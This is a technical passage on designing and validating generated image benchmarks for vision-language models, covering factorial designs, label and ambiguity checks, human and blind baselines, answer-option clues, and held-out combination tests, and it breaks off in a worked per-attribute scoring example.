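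In *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025), the user lists the variables to test and sets a fixed value for everything else, such as the camera angle and lighting. Blender then renders chess or poker scenes to match. One experiment varied only the number of chess pieces, from 1 to 21, with ten images for each number. GPT-4.1 counted correctly up to five pieces, was off by about one on average from six to 15, and did worse above that. Because the camera and lighting were fixed, the decline in accuracy must come from the number of pieces or something that changes with it, such as crowding.

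The weakness of this approach is that the result may depend on the values held fixed. GPT-4.1 tended to count slightly too many chess pieces but too few poker cards, so testing only one of the games would have given the wrong idea of its errors in general. When Arnould and colleagues study two variables, they cross them. To study blur, they combined one to four objects with five levels of blur and made several images of each combination. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) also argues for changing several things together, including the wording of the prompt.

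Changing one factor at a time cannot reveal an interaction, which is an effect of one factor that depends on the level of another. Suppose a model fails on every shape that is both small and turned to a diagonal, which is a sixth of the 864 cells. A researcher who starts from the large upright T would test small upright shapes and large diagonal ones, and the model would get them all right. If the researcher started from a small T instead, the model would fail on every diagonal, and the researcher might conclude that it can't handle diagonals at any size.

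Crossing also makes better use of the images, because each one provides evidence about all four factors. The full suite has 8,640 images, with 2,880 at each size. Dividing them among the 21 cells would give only about 411 to each.

Generators usually sample at random when there are too many combinations to include them all. In CLEVR, just three objects can have 96³ = 884,736 combinations of attributes, even before their positions are chosen. Random samples reveal common interactions but miss some combinations. If the program drew 864 images at random from the small suite's 864 cells, about 318 cells would have no images. Rizzoli and colleagues criticise CLEVR and SHAPES for not ensuring that scenes are evenly distributed.

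Their own suite combines both methods. For single objects, they crossed four shapes, six colours, three kinds of sheen and 81 grid squares, which gave 5,832 scenes. Putting three objects in every possible set of squares would have taken 511,920 scenes for each assignment of questions and objects to test, so they crossed nine larger sections of the grid instead and picked a random square within each section. This reduced the total to 4,374.

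A fractional design tests a subset of cells chosen to keep the factors balanced. For every pair of levels from two factors to appear equally often, the number of cells must be a multiple of both 32, the number of shape and orientation pairs, and 27, the number of size and location pairs. The smallest such number is 864, which is the size of the whole suite, so no smaller subset can be perfectly balanced.

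Treating location as two factors, row and column, allows a smaller set of cells. The researcher numbers the sizes, rows and columns 0, 1 and 2, and keeps only the cells where the three numbers add up to 0, 3 or 6. This leaves 288 cells, and each size still appears in every row and every column. But each location has only one size. Small shapes, for example, appear only at top left, middle right and bottom centre. If the model fails at top left, the researcher can't tell whether it has trouble with that corner or only with small shapes there.

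The table compares the four designs. The costs assume the rate Arnould and colleagues paid for the chess experiment, $0.44 for 210 images on GPT-4.1.

| Design | Cells with images | Images | Cost | Finds the failure on small diagonal shapes? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time, from a large T | 21 | 210 | $0.44 | No | All interactions |
| Random sample | about 546 | 864 | $1.81 | Yes | Failures confined to a few cells |
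| One-third fraction | 288 | 2,880 | $6.03 | Yes | Interactions between size and location |
| Fully crossed | 864 | 8,640 | $18.10 | Yes | Effects of anything held fixed |

At these prices, there is little reason not to cross four factors. The chess experiment took 734 seconds, so the full suite would take over eight hours at the same speed, though sending several requests at once would shorten that. The cheaper designs become useful when there are more factors, or when each answer costs much more because the model reasons at length.

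A researcher can also cross the factors of interest and balance the rest. Ogata and colleagues made 1,600 images of animals with unusual skins by crossing eight animals, five textures, five patterns and eight combinations of background, camera view and posture. They balanced backgrounds and postures rather than crossing them, so that no background predicted a posture or an animal. Each texture came in four colours, so that colour didn't predict the texture.

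### Plain drawings, 3D scenes and image models

A generator can draw the same scene description in very different styles. Plain drawings are easy to produce and exact. Kumar's program, for example, draws black circles and squares on white, and the same settings always give the same pixels. But such images look little like photographs, so a model may do badly on them because the style is unfamiliar.

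3D rendering adds perspective, shadows and realistic materials, and the program still has a record of where everything is. It also makes the factors harder to separate, since an object further from the camera looks smaller and may be partly hidden. Rizzoli and colleagues chose flat drawings because they thought CLEVR's shadows, reflections and hidden objects could confuse the results. Karazija and colleagues added complexity in separate versions of their dataset. One has textured objects on a plain background and another has plain objects on textured backgrounds, so a researcher can see whether object or background texture causes problems.

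Arnould and colleagues checked whether results on rendered scenes carry over to photographs. They matched 80 chess photographs, each showing one to eight pieces, to rendered images. For six of the eight models, the average counts on the two sets correlated above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they averaged the answers for each number of pieces before comparing them. Any model whose average counts rise steadily with the true number would show a high correlation, even if it made more mistakes on one set.

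Image models can make the pictures even more realistic, but they don't always follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues used one to turn exact drawings into photographs, for example tangled loops into ropes. Ogata and colleagues used one to put new skins on their animals, and human annotators accepted only 1,103 of the 1,600 images. Such losses waste work and can also undo a crossed design. If the image model fails more often at some combinations, such as feathers on a pig, those combinations end up with fewer images or none, and the factors are no longer independent.

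For the 864-cell suite, plain drawings are the safest start because they fill every cell. If a model does badly on them, the researcher can render the same 8,640 descriptions in another style. The answers stay the same, so a difference in accuracy would come from the style.

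## Checking the suite before using it

A generator can run without an error and still produce a bad test. It may save the wrong answer with an image, draw an item that has two correct answers, or leave a clue that gives the answer away. Researchers need to find these faults before they test a model, because a strange score can come from the model or from the items, and they can rarely tell which from the score alone. The table lists six checks in order, with the results to expect for the 864-cell suite, where the model chooses among four shapes.

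| Check | What it finds | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare images with their records | Wrong answers or wrong factor levels | No mismatches |
| Look for a second correct answer | Ambiguous items | None |
| Ask people to take the test | Unreadable images, unclear questions | Close to 100% |
| Always give the same answer | Answers or positions that are too common | 25% |
| Remove the image (blind baseline) | Clues in the question or the options | About 25% |
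| Train a simple model on crude image features | Clues in the image other than the concept | Far above 25% |

The last result is a fault in the suite.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous items

A bug can make an image disagree with its answer, even though a program produces both from the same record. For example, some drawing programs rotate shapes anticlockwise by default. If the generator used one of these, a T recorded at 45 degrees clockwise would appear at 315. The answer "T" would still be right and the overall accuracy would not change, but the results for 45 and 315 degrees would be swapped.

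The simplest check is to compare some images with their records. If 1% of the records were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one error about 95% of the time. A bug in the generator usually affects every image with a certain setting, so a smaller sample can work if it covers all the settings. For the rotation error, 32 images are enough, one for each pair of shape and orientation.

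Researchers can also run a generator on problems whose answers they already know. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) did this for grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to new grids. An earlier, hand-made collection called ConceptARC sorts such puzzles under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The researchers wrote programs for all the ConceptARC puzzles in their generator's language and confirmed that these programs reproduced the original solutions.

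That showed that the generator's parts worked, but new combinations of parts could still go wrong. Mondorf and colleagues therefore reviewed all 1,600 puzzles in their new collection, ConceptARC-100, by hand. They found and corrected about 99 puzzles (6.2%) in which the generator had applied the rule inconsistently or the examples did not determine the rule. ConceptARC-100 has 100 puzzles per concept, so if all the faults had been in one concept, almost every puzzle for that concept would have been bad. It is therefore safer to count faults separately for each concept or cell.

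A puzzle can have a correct answer and still test the wrong concept. To check for this, an independent annotator assigned each puzzle to one of the 16 concepts and chose the intended one 96.75% of the time.

Image-generating models make many more errors than programs that draw shapes directly. In the study by Ogata and colleagues, 1,103 of the 1,600 AI-generated animals passed review. Without the review, almost a third of the images would have had a wrong label for shape, texture or pattern.

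Ambiguity is harder to spot, because the recorded answer is correct but so is another one. To find it, a researcher can change the record so that the answer changes, then draw the image again. If the image looks the same, it is ambiguous. The 864-cell suite has 96 combinations of shape, size and orientation, which should produce 96 different images when drawn in one colour and without the random shifts. A suite that included rotated circles would fail this check, because a circle looks the same at every orientation.

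In 3D scenes, the usual cause is something hidden. A benchmark from October 2026 contains images of objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, seen from two opposite sides, with questions such as how many blocks there are of each colour. Its generator removed each block in turn and rejected the object if the outline barely changed in either view. After the experiments, the researchers ran a separate program that recoloured, removed or added one block at a time and rendered the result. For one of the 100 objects, recolouring a block changed neither image, so nobody could have worked out the correct colour counts from the images. The generator had accepted this object because removing the block changed the outline by 29 pixels in one view. Leaving the object out changed each model's accuracy on each task by at most one percentage point.

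The wording of a task can also allow more than one correct answer. In the unknown-concept task by Ogata and colleagues, the evidence determines the answer only if a single property defines the concept. When the prompt left out this assumption and the kinds of property involved, Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from about 90% to 75%, and GPT-6.1 Terra's from 89% to 71%. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble working out which properties to consider. But without the assumption, several rules fit the evidence and give different answers for some of the test images, so part of the drop may be due to the ambiguous prompt.

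A model's success on an item can show that the item is solvable. At least one model solved all ten test grids in 68.88% of the ConceptARC-100 puzzles. This is good evidence that those puzzles work, but the rest could be faulty or just hard. Ogata and colleagues instead told models the rule, and 15 of the 16 open models then scored at least 97.6%. This shows that the recorded answers follow from the rule, but not that the examples are enough to find the rule.

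### Human accuracy

If people who know the shapes cannot name them in the 864-cell suite, something is wrong with the images or the question. A few volunteers are enough to find serious problems, such as small shapes too blurred to recognise.

Thirty volunteers took the coloured-blocks test, each answering one question from every task. They got 93.3% right when counting the blocks of each colour, but only 23.3% when comparing the structures of two objects. When judging whether an object's outline was symmetrical, they got 53.3% right, less than the 58% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. A model that scores 58% on symmetry is therefore not doing worse than people. Thirty answers give only a rough figure (the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 70%), but they are enough to show that people find the task hard too.

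How researchers collect human answers affects the comparison with a model. For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues gave 5,500 questions to crowd workers and took the majority of three workers' answers to each. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. A model that answers each question once should be compared with one worker, or it should also be scored on the majority of three answers.

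Selection also raises human scores. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about real photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review cut them to 522. Reviewers dropped questions whose answers they couldn't all agree on and questions that only required looking closely. Twenty other people then scored 93.1%. This is strong evidence that the remaining questions are clear, but it doesn't show that people would get 93% of all such questions right, because the reviewers had already removed the ones they disagreed about.

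### Constant answers and blind baselines

The constant-answer score is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Researchers can calculate it from the list of correct answers without running a model. In the block benchmark, one question asks whether an object has a column taller than a given height, and always giving the more common answer scores 77%. The best model scored 90%, only 13 points above the constant-answer score, though 40 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

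If a suite has several kinds of question, each kind needs its own constant-answer score. For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues tested a baseline that always gave the most common training answer for each question type. It scored 50% on questions about whether an object exists and 35% on counting questions.

A blind baseline measures how well a model can do without the image. Such a model can do better than always giving the same answer by using clues in the question. The network that saw only CLEVR's questions got 42% on counting and 60% on existence, where Johnson and colleagues suspect that it used the length of the question.

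A model can beat chance by using a clue such as question length, even when the answers are balanced overall. Suppose a suite has 50 short questions and 50 long ones, and the answer is "yes" to 30 of the short ones and 20 of the long ones. Half of all the answers are "yes", but a model that says "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones gets 30 right in each group and scores 60%. To remove the clue, the generator has to balance the answers separately for each question length.

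The blind score is also the right baseline for judging models that receive the image. On CLEVR's counting questions, a network given both the image and the question did no better than the blind network, which was given only the question. The best model, which could focus on parts of the image, scored 52%, only ten points above the blind network.

Researchers can test a vision-language model without the image, but the result depends on how that model answers when it can't see anything. In the block benchmark, three models without images all answered "3" whenever the question asked how many levels of an object were visible, which was right 43% of the time. On the question about tall columns, Qwen3.5-27B always gave the more common answer and scored 77%, while Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash always gave the other one and scored 23%. A researcher who ran only Gemma would have wrongly concluded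 that no model could do well on this question without the image, so it is worth also calculating the score from always giving the most common answer.

GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on the 522 questions about photographs and videos, and 6.6% when Guo and colleagues removed the pictures. Without them, it passed only four questions on all three attempts, although it passed 67 at least once. Most of those 67 had two possible answers, such as whether a boat passed in front of another or behind it. This suggests that few of the questions can be answered reliably without the pictures.

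However, the instructions for the blind run told the model not to guess and to say if it lacked information, so the 6.6% may understate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. One question that the model passed on its first attempt asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model answered a flood or a flow of mud and debris, and invented uprooted trees as evidence. For a blind baseline, it would be better to tell the model to give its best guess every time.

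### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice questions can give away the answer through its position. A deliberate test of this with the block benchmark used a question about how many blocks an object contained. The options were five numbers in ascending order, and the correct one was always third. Gemma4-31B scored 78% with the images. Without them, it chose the third option every time and scored 100%. When it had the images but had to write the number itself, it scored only 35%.

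Shuffling the options would not have fully solved this problem. If the options are 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 and the correct answer is always the middle value, a model can still pick 11 after shuffling. The generator would also have to vary whether the correct number is the smallest, the largest or somewhere in between.

RAVEN, a set of generated puzzles from 2019, had a similar flaw. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight options. The generator made the seven wrong options by changing one property of the correct answer at a time. Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that this made the correct answer easy to find from the options alone.

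Suppose the correct answer is a small black triangle. Two of the wrong options have a different shape, two have a different size and three have a different colour. Of the eight options, six are triangles, six are small and five are black. A model that picks the most common shape, size and colour will choose the small black triangle without using the grid. Networks given only the options did far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

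Hu and colleagues fixed this by changing how the generator makes the wrong options. It starts with the correct answer and makes a copy with one property changed, such as a square instead of the triangle. It then copies both with a different size, which makes four options, and copies all four with a different colour, which makes eight. The eight options form a crossed design with two levels for each of three properties. Half are triangles, half are small and half are black, so no option stands out. The accuracy of networks that saw only the options fell to about chance.

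The 864-cell suite avoids both problems. It uses the same four options for every image, and every order of the options appears equally often with each shape. Always choosing the first option scores exactly 25%, as does always answering "heart". A blind model that varies its answers should also score close to 25%. With 8,640 images, it would rarely score above 26% by luck, so a higher score would be a reason to look for a clue to the answer.

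### Clues in the image

To look for clues in the image itself, which a blind baseline can't detect, a researcher can train a simple model on a few crude measurements, such as the number of coloured pixels, the average brightness or the width of the drawing. If the simple model does well, a larger model could also do well without learning the concept. Fleuret and colleagues ran a check of this kind on one of the SVRT problems, and their test of how spread out the black pixels were solved it with a 9% error rate.

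The 864-cell suite fails this check. A heart covers more pixels than an L of the same diameter, and four shapes in three sizes give only 12 areas, which rotation barely changes. Unless two of these areas happen to be equal, you can identify the shape in almost every image from the count of coloured pixels alone, using a table of 12 numbers.

This matters if the researcher trains a model on the suite, because the model could learn which pixel count belongs to which shape and nothing else. A vision-language model that has never seen these images can't have learned that, so its score isn't affected. Before using the suite for training, the researcher should let the generator pick any size between 48 and 192 pixels. The largest T would then have 16 times the area of the smallest, and the ranges for the four shapes would overlap so much that the pixel count would be a much weaker clue to the shape.

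Ogata and colleagues used a stronger baseline of a similar kind. They used three vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They counted a test image as showing the concept if it resembled the example more than it resembled the counterexamples on average. This rule involves no reasoning about which property matters. It scored about 61% overall, where guessing gives 50%, but between 70% and 75% when the concept was a shape. A vision-language model that scores 72% on the shape questions may therefore only be comparing overall appearance. Several of the smaller models did worse than this baseline.

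### What new items protect against

A suite can pass all these checks and still give a misleading score if the model was trained on it. Generating new images with new seeds prevents memorised answers from raising the score, because those images did not exist when the model was trained.

Generating test images with new seeds doesn't help if the model has trained on other output from the same generator. The new images still have the same style, come with the same kinds of question, and contain any clues that the generator leaves in all its images. A model can learn rules that work only on this generator's images, and it will do just as well on the test images because they follow the same rules.

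This effect can be large. Mondorf and colleagues trained a model with about 18 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. Trained from scratch on the three examples that come with each ConceptARC-100 puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids. When they trained it again on 24 examples per puzzle, made with the generator, it solved 77.4% of the same test grids, still without having seen them in training. That was more than any of the large reasoning models they tested.

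The small model also learned a separate code for each of the 1,600 puzzles, which identified the rule to apply to a test grid. It could not have used these codes on a puzzle with a new rule. A high score after such training is evidence that the model learned these particular rules, but not that it can work out a rule from a few examples, as the large models had to. Training on generated data can also improve larger models. One model's accuracy at counting blocks by colour rose from 3.0% to 68.6% after training on 800 generated objects.

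Companies rarely publish their training data, so an outsider often can't tell whether a model has trained on a public generator. As a precaution, testers can write a second generator for the same concept, with different drawing code, and keep it private. A model that has learned the concept should do about equally well on both. Puebla and Bowers's same–different network did much worse when other generators drew filled shapes or arrows.

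## Holding out combinations when training is also controlled

Researchers who generate the training data themselves can leave chosen combinations out and test the model on them. If the model succeeds, it can't be because it learned each of those combinations separately.

An ordinary random split doesn't offer this. Suppose a researcher trains a model on nine of the ten images in every cell of the 864-cell suite and tests it on the tenth. The test images are new, but the training set includes, for example, a small T at top left, turned by 45 degrees, in nine other colours. The small model trained on ConceptARC-100 puzzles had a similar advantage.

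### Three kinds of held-out test

Researchers can leave out values between those the model sees, values beyond them, or pairings of values it sees only separately. The table shows how each option would work with the sizes in the 864-cell suite.

| Test | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation (values between those seen) | Shapes of 48 and 192 pixels | Shapes of 96 pixels |
| Extrapolation (values beyond those seen) | Shapes of 48 and 96 pixels | Shapes of 192 pixels |
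| Held-out combination (new pairing of seen values) | Ts of 48 and 96 pixels, other shapes in all sizes | Ts of 192 pixels |

Interpolation and extrapolation only make sense for a factor whose levels have an order. Shapes such as a T and a heart have no order. Orientations do, but it is circular, so leaving out 315 degrees tests interpolation between 270 degrees and upright (0 degrees), even though 315 is the highest number on the list.

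A low score on the held-out cells can have several causes, and two comparisons help to separate them. Testing the model on new images from the training cells shows whether it learned the task at all. Testing a second model, trained on every cell, shows whether the held-out cells are hard even for a model that has trained on them. If the second model also fails on large Ts, their absence from the first model's training doesn't explain its failure.

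### CLEVR's colour swap

Johnson and colleagues used held-out combinations to test whether models had learned colour and shape as separate properties. They trained the models on a version of CLEVR (A) in which cubes and cylinders have separate palettes, so there are no red cubes, for example. They then tested the models on both A and a version with the palettes swapped (B).

Spheres come in all eight colours in both versions, so they serve as a control. All the models named the colours of spheres about equally well in A and B, so the B images were not harder in general. The best model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in A to 51% in B. Its accuracy on their material (metal or rubber) fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy on material did not fall.

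These questions concern the same unfamiliar objects. If the best model had been unable to process a red cube, it should have had as much trouble with the cube's material as with its colour. In the version A training data, an object's shape narrowed its colour from eight possibilities to four but gave no information about its material. Accuracy fell most on colour, which the model could partly predict from shape. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned strong biases about the colours of objects and could not overcome them.

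The contrast is somewhat smaller than the raw percentages suggest, because a guess is right half the time for material and only an eighth of the time for colour. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the colour score falls from 83 to 44 and the material score from 80 to 62. The model was also still using the objects' actual colours, since always choosing from the palette paired with each shape in training would have scored 0% on cubes and cylinders in version B.

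Such errors may not reflect a lack of understanding. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) points out that if a training set has no yellow circles, a network can learn that anything yellow is unlikely to be a circle, which is true of all the data it has seen. In the paper's tests, small classifiers had to recognise new pairings of shape and size. They did no better than guessing on dSprites and reached at most about 30% on an easier dataset, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

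The training data does not show whether a missing pairing is impossible or has just not come up. People tend to assume it has just not come up. Someone who has seen only blue squares and red circles, for example, can still recognise a red square. A held-out combination therefore tests whether a model treats missing pairings as possible by default, as well as whether it can recognise red things and squares.

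### How many combinations to leave out

The result also depends on how much of the data is missing. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained variational autoencoders on versions of dSprites with small or large parts removed. These networks compress an image into a few numbers and redraw it from those numbers.

- In the mildest condition, they divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 243 blocks, and removed one block: small ellipses at bottom right within a certain range of rotations.
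- In the next, they removed all squares in the right half of the image, which is a sixth of the dataset. The networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- In the extrapolation condition, they removed every shape in the right half.

All the networks could redraw the missing ellipses. None could extrapolate, and none could redraw squares on the right. Instead of the square, some drew a blob in the correct place and others drew a different shape that had appeared there in training.

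Success with the ellipses is weak evidence that a network treats shape and position as independent. The network had seen ellipses slightly higher up, slightly larger or turned a little further, so it could have relied on similarity to its training images. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) discusses the suggestion that some earlier reports of success had used this easy condition. A report of success on "unseen combinations" means little unless it includes how many combinations were left out and how close they were to the training cells.

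Montero and colleagues were mainly interested in disentanglement, which means that each of a network's internal numbers tracks one factor. Disentanglement made no difference to how well their networks handled new combinations, though many researchers had expected it to help. Even a network given the true shape, size, rotation and position as input failed to draw squares on the right, because the part of the network that draws had never learned to combine that shape with that position.

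This also limits what we can conclude about recognition from the experiment, since a network could identify a square on the right and still be unable to draw it. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) provides some evidence of this. In one test, four of the 12 shapes, including T and F, never appeared in the training images turned by more than 180 degrees. An object-centric model, which is designed to represent objects separately, handled the new combinations well, and the paper attributes its remaining errors to the drawing stage. An ordinary autoencoder failed, especially at rotations far from those it had seen. The general link between disentanglement and handling new combinations is still unclear, according to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026).

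In a study of recognition, *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) directly varied the number of combinations in training. One of their datasets has 15,000 realistic computer-generated images of five car models seen from five ranges of angles, which make a five-by-five grid of combinations. The researchers held out five cells, one in each row and column, so that each car model and each range of angles was missing equally often. They then trained networks on a growing number of the other 20 cells, keeping the total number of images the same.

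With more combinations in training, each one had fewer images, and accuracy on the familiar combinations fell somewhat, but accuracy on the five unseen combinations rose substantially. Madan and colleagues checked that this gain did not come only from the training angles being closer to the held-out ones. The result favours spreading a fixed number of images over many combinations, with few images of each.

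Using two networks also helped. One network that identified both the car and the angle did slightly better on familiar combinations than two separate networks, but much worse on unseen ones. To find out why, Madan and colleagues scored each neuron, a single unit in the network, on two properties. Selectivity compares the neuron's average activity for its preferred car, a, with its average activity for the other cars, b. Invariance is high if activity for the preferred car hardly changes with the angle:

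selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity across angles)

A neuron's combined score is the square root of the product of its selectivity and invariance. A neuron with average activity of 0.8 for a Ford Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars has a selectivity of 0.6. If its activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across angles, its invariance is 0.8 and its combined score is about 0.69. The same method gives scores for neurons that respond to angles. Networks with higher scores did better on unseen combinations, though this correlation does not prove that the specialised neurons caused the improvement.

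### Comparing the three tests

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, ran all three kinds of test on generated matrix puzzles like those in RAVEN. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. In the rule "the number of shapes increases along the row", the relation is "increases", the object type is "shape" and the attribute is "number". There are 29 possible rules.

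The researchers trained the best-performing of the models they had tried, a network that compares the pictures in pairs. The table gives its accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind as in training and on the held-out puzzles. Random guessing would get 12.5% right.

| What is new in the held-out puzzles | Same kind as training (%) | Held out (%) | Held out, after training to name the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
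| Nothing except the images | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Sizes or shades between those seen | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Rules made of familiar parts | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Sizes or shades beyond those seen | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

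Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different rows, because some sets of puzzles are harder than others. The fall within each row is more informative. It was smallest for interpolation, at 14.6 points, and largest for extrapolation, at 52.1.

The rows in between show that "new pairing" can mean different things. The network could often handle two familiar rules it had never seen together, but it could not handle a new rule built from familiar parts. In one condition, it had trained on rules about the colour of lines and the size of shapes, but it scored no better than guessing on rules about the colour of shapes, which were absent from training. Anyone claiming that a model can recombine what it knows therefore needs to specify which pieces it can recombine.

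In another experiment, the network also had to name the relations, objects and attributes in each training puzzle. This raised its accuracy on new pairs of attributes from 27.2% to 51.7%, but barely improved accuracy on rules about the colour of shapes and did not improve extrapolation. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may not have properly perceived sizes and shades outside its training data. If so, the extrapolation result is weak evidence about whether it had learned the rules. One way to check would be to test whether it can tell which of two unfamiliar shades is darker. Later work, such as *Slot Abstractors* (2024), uses the same eight conditions.

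Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, asked models for the factors themselves, such as the size and position of an object. They trained over 2,000 models with 17 methods. Because most of the answers are numbers, they measured how far off each answer was:

R² = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the factor)

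A model with perfect answers scores 1. A score of 0 means the model's errors are as large as the factor's normal spread, and worse models score below 0. The table gives a simple convolutional network's scores, multiplied by 100. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a coloured room, and MPI3D has photographs of objects on a robot arm.

| Dataset | Random split | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Held-out combinations |
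|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 82.3 | 83.1 | 57.7 | 33.1 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 | 100.0 |
| MPI3D | 99.8 | 26.3 | 18.3 | 34.7 |

The perfect score on held-out combinations in Shapes3D is weak evidence that the network separates one factor from another. The floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so it can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, it has to find the tip of the robot arm before it can name the colour there. Computer-generated versions of the MPI3D scenes gave similar results to the photographs, so the difficulty didn't come from using photographs.

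The low score on dSprites also came from a test with a far larger gap in the training data than one block in 243. The training images all had the shape in one of the first three columns, the first three rows or the first four of 40 orientations. The test set contained everything else, about 74% of the dataset.

Symmetry also lowered the scores, because a square looks the same in four orientations and its image doesn't show which one the generator recorded. When Schott and colleagues kept only rotations below 90 degrees, the simple network's score rose to 100 on the random split and from 33.1 to 53.3 on held-out combinations. DenseNet, a deeper network, improved from 65.4 to 97.6 on held-out combinations. Ambiguous labels may therefore explain much of the apparent failure to recombine, although the narrower range of rotations could also have made the task easier.

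In a further test, only one factor was outside the training range. The models got that factor wrong but were still fairly accurate on the others, much as CLEVR's best model could usually name the material of a cube whose colour it got wrong. To measure the errors, Schott and colleagues divided the distance between the model's answer and the training average by the distance between the correct answer and that average. For example, if the training sizes are 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5, and a model answers 4 for an object of size 6, the ratio is 1.5 / 3.5, or about 0.43. Nearly all the ratios were below 1, so the models tended to give answers within the training range.

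Pretraining on photographs had mixed effects. On MPI3D, it raised a ResNet-50's extrapolation score from 22.0 to 54.1, but the model's score on held-out combinations stayed about the same (26.3 without pretraining, 23.8 with it). The researchers did not control which sizes and positions appeared in the photographs, so the extrapolation test may not have required the pretrained model to extrapolate.

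### Setting two cues against each other

In a cue-conflict test, two features predict the label equally well in training but predict different labels in the test images. For example, in the training images of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used, each shape appeared only in its own two corners. The table shows how a model that uses only shape or only position would score on different test images.

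| Test images | Accuracy using shape | Accuracy using location |
|---|---|---|
| Same layout as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Shapes in random corners | 100% | 50% |
| Stars and moons swap corners | 100% | 0% |

Only the last row is a cue conflict. It gives clearer evidence than random corners, where a score of 50% could mean that the model uses location or that its answers are close to random because the images are unfamiliar. With only two possible answers, random answers would be right about half the time, so a score near 0% is very unlikely to come from unfamiliarity alone. With more than two possible answers, the researcher should count separately how often the model follows each cue and how often it follows neither.

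Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied which of such cues networks represent. They generated datasets in which they controlled how well each feature predicted the label. When two features predicted it equally well, the network mainly represented one of them. This tended to be the feature that was easier to read from the untrained network with a probe, a small model trained to read a property from another model's internal activations. In some cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

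A cue conflict shows which cue a network uses, but not whether it could learn the other one. A network that sorts stars and moons by location might learn to sort them by shape if location gave no information. To find out, the researcher can train a second copy on images where only shape predicts the label. If this copy succeeds, the first network could have learned shape, but its training images didn't require it to. Using location was not a mistake, because both rules fit every one of those images and only the researcher knew which one was intended.

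### Removing a concept from part of the training

The models in these experiments were mostly small and trained for one task. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) applied the approach to models with 2.3 billion parameters that learn both to answer questions about images and to generate images from text. It used about a million CLEVR-style scenes, with eight colours and eight shapes.

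The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from one of the two tasks and kept it in the other. For example, a model might be trained to draw yellow objects but have no questions or captions that mentioned yellow in its training data. They compared this model with one trained on yellow in both tasks and one trained on it in neither, using 100 test items for each concept.

Colours and shapes did not carry over between answering questions and drawing, in either direction. A model trained to draw yellow objects was no better at naming yellow than one trained without the colour. Spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects carried over partly from answering questions to drawing. In the other direction, only counting improved, and the benefit was small.

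This is a harder test than a new pairing such as a red cube. The model had read the word "yellow" in instructions for drawing, but it had never had to give it as an answer. It might have recognised the colour without knowing that "yellow" was the right reply. To check, the researchers put the missing concept back and trained the models for another 2,000 steps. Models that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to name it faster, and their average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 points higher than that of models with no earlier exposure. Answering questions about a colour did not help a model learn to draw it. A model that scores zero on a held-out concept can therefore still have learned something useful about it, which researchers can detect only by measuring how quickly the model then learns the concept.

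The study used a single random seed, and with 100 items the margin of error on a score can reach 10 points in either direction, so small differences such as the one for counting are uncertain. The researchers also did not fully control the training. In the default setup, the model receives images through SigLIP-2, an encoder already trained on images and captions from the web. The researchers could keep yellow out of their own questions and captions, but the encoder's training data almost certainly included it.

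## Breaking the score down by attribute

After running a model on a crossed suite, a researcher has one record per image, containing the level of every factor, the correct answer and the model's answer. A per-attribute breakdown groups these records by one or more factors and gives the accuracy for each group.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model tested on the 864-cell suite names every shape correctly except those that are both small and rotated to a diagonal (45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees). It names 46% of those correctly, whatever their shape or location.

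A third of the images show small shapes and half show diagonal ones, so a sixth show both. That is 144 cells, or 1,440 of the 8,640 images. The model gets about 662 of these right, along with all 7,200 others:

overall score = (7,200 + 662) / 8,640 = 91%

small shapes = (1,440 + 662) / 2,880 = 73%

diagonal orientations = (2,880 + 662) / 4,320 = 82%

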